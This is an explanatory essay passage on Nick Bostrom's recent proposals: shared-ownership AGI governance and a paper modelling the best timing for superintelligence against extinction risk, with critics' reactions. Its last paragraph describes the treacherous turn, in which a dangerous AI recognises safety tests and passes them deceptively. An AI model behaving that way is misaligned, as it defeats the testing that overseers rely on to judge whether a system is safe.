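Bostrom then turned to who should build the technology. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and that people worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Governments would set safety rules and reduce the risk of a state confiscating the companies. The companies would strengthen their internal governance, and countries could add international agreements where feasible.

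Bostrom compares his model with a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a body like Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites. He considers his model more inclusive and practical, and better suited to the incentives of those involved, especially if little time remains. He also calls it "basically the status quo" and says in an online preface that he does not hold it with very high conviction.

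One argument for the model, explained in *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, is that courts and investors have long tested property rights, whereas a new world body would have no track record. Shared ownership, like a windfall clause, might also make a race less dangerous, because a team that owned part of its rival would mind losing less.

But shares benefit only those who own them. If a company's value rises a hundredfold, someone who invested $1,000 has $100,000, while someone with no savings has nothing unless a government invests for them. The model also has the same main weakness as the windfall clause, because no court could enforce a shareholder's rights against a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

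### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had called for a global ban on building it. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die at once in an operation but will die anyway without it.

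In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This figure depends heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. The table shows the highest acceptable risk if the choice is between launching now and never launching. The last column applies the 3 per cent annual discount rate that Bostrom uses later in the paper.

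| Average life after success | All years count equally | Later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years, as good as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |
| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |

These risks are still very high. But the choice is rarely now or never, and waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, when the risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points.

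The model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It spreads the 40 years evenly by assuming that one person in 40 dies every year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. With the actual death rate, cutting the risk by about half a percentage point would justify a year's delay.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study it and use it to help. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. For many settings, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires someone to be able to stop when commercial and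 military pressure would probably be strongest.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while the young and healthy can wait longer. Bostrom argues that the best date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. He considers the view that 70 years make a full life, which would favour a longer wait, but rejects it because superintelligence might restore old people's health.

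He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push research into secret military programmes, or need such strict enforcement that governments become more authoritarian. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban. These are real possibilities, but he gives no probabilities for them, and the list cannot show that pausing is more dangerous than going ahead.

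### What Bostrom kept from the book

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the timing paper under the headline that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's position accelerationist and abhorrent. At 58 he is older than most people, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing than most to take the risk, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Both descriptions go further than the paper, in which Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. But Haggstrom's alarm is understandable, because in many of the paper's scenarios the best launch date is earlier than the default one.

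Bostrom reaches these results by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, he had called reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". An impersonal perspective includes everyone who might live in the future, so a year's delay does very little harm compared with extinction. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from this perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made survival more likely. He had already distinguished the two perspectives while at FHI, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

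The two works can both be right because they address different questions. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too but left it for later work that "might never get done". In the paper's online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not defend the narrower view as the correct one. But his emphasis has changed. In 2014 he wrote mostly about the danger of building superintelligence carelessly, and he now gives much more attention to what would be lost by building it late.

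Bostrom still thinks a badly aligned superintelligence could kill everyone and that safety research is valuable. He also still worries that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, creating an overhang that then allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities. His models include a single moment of launch, though he notes that the real process may be more gradual. The investment proposal gives companies and existing governments a larger role than they have in the book's scenario, where one project takes control.

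His model of safety testing, however, leaves out the treacherous turn, his warning in *Superintelligence* that a dangerous machine might recognise the tests and pass them all. In the model, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time, so repeated passes are good evidence that it is safe.
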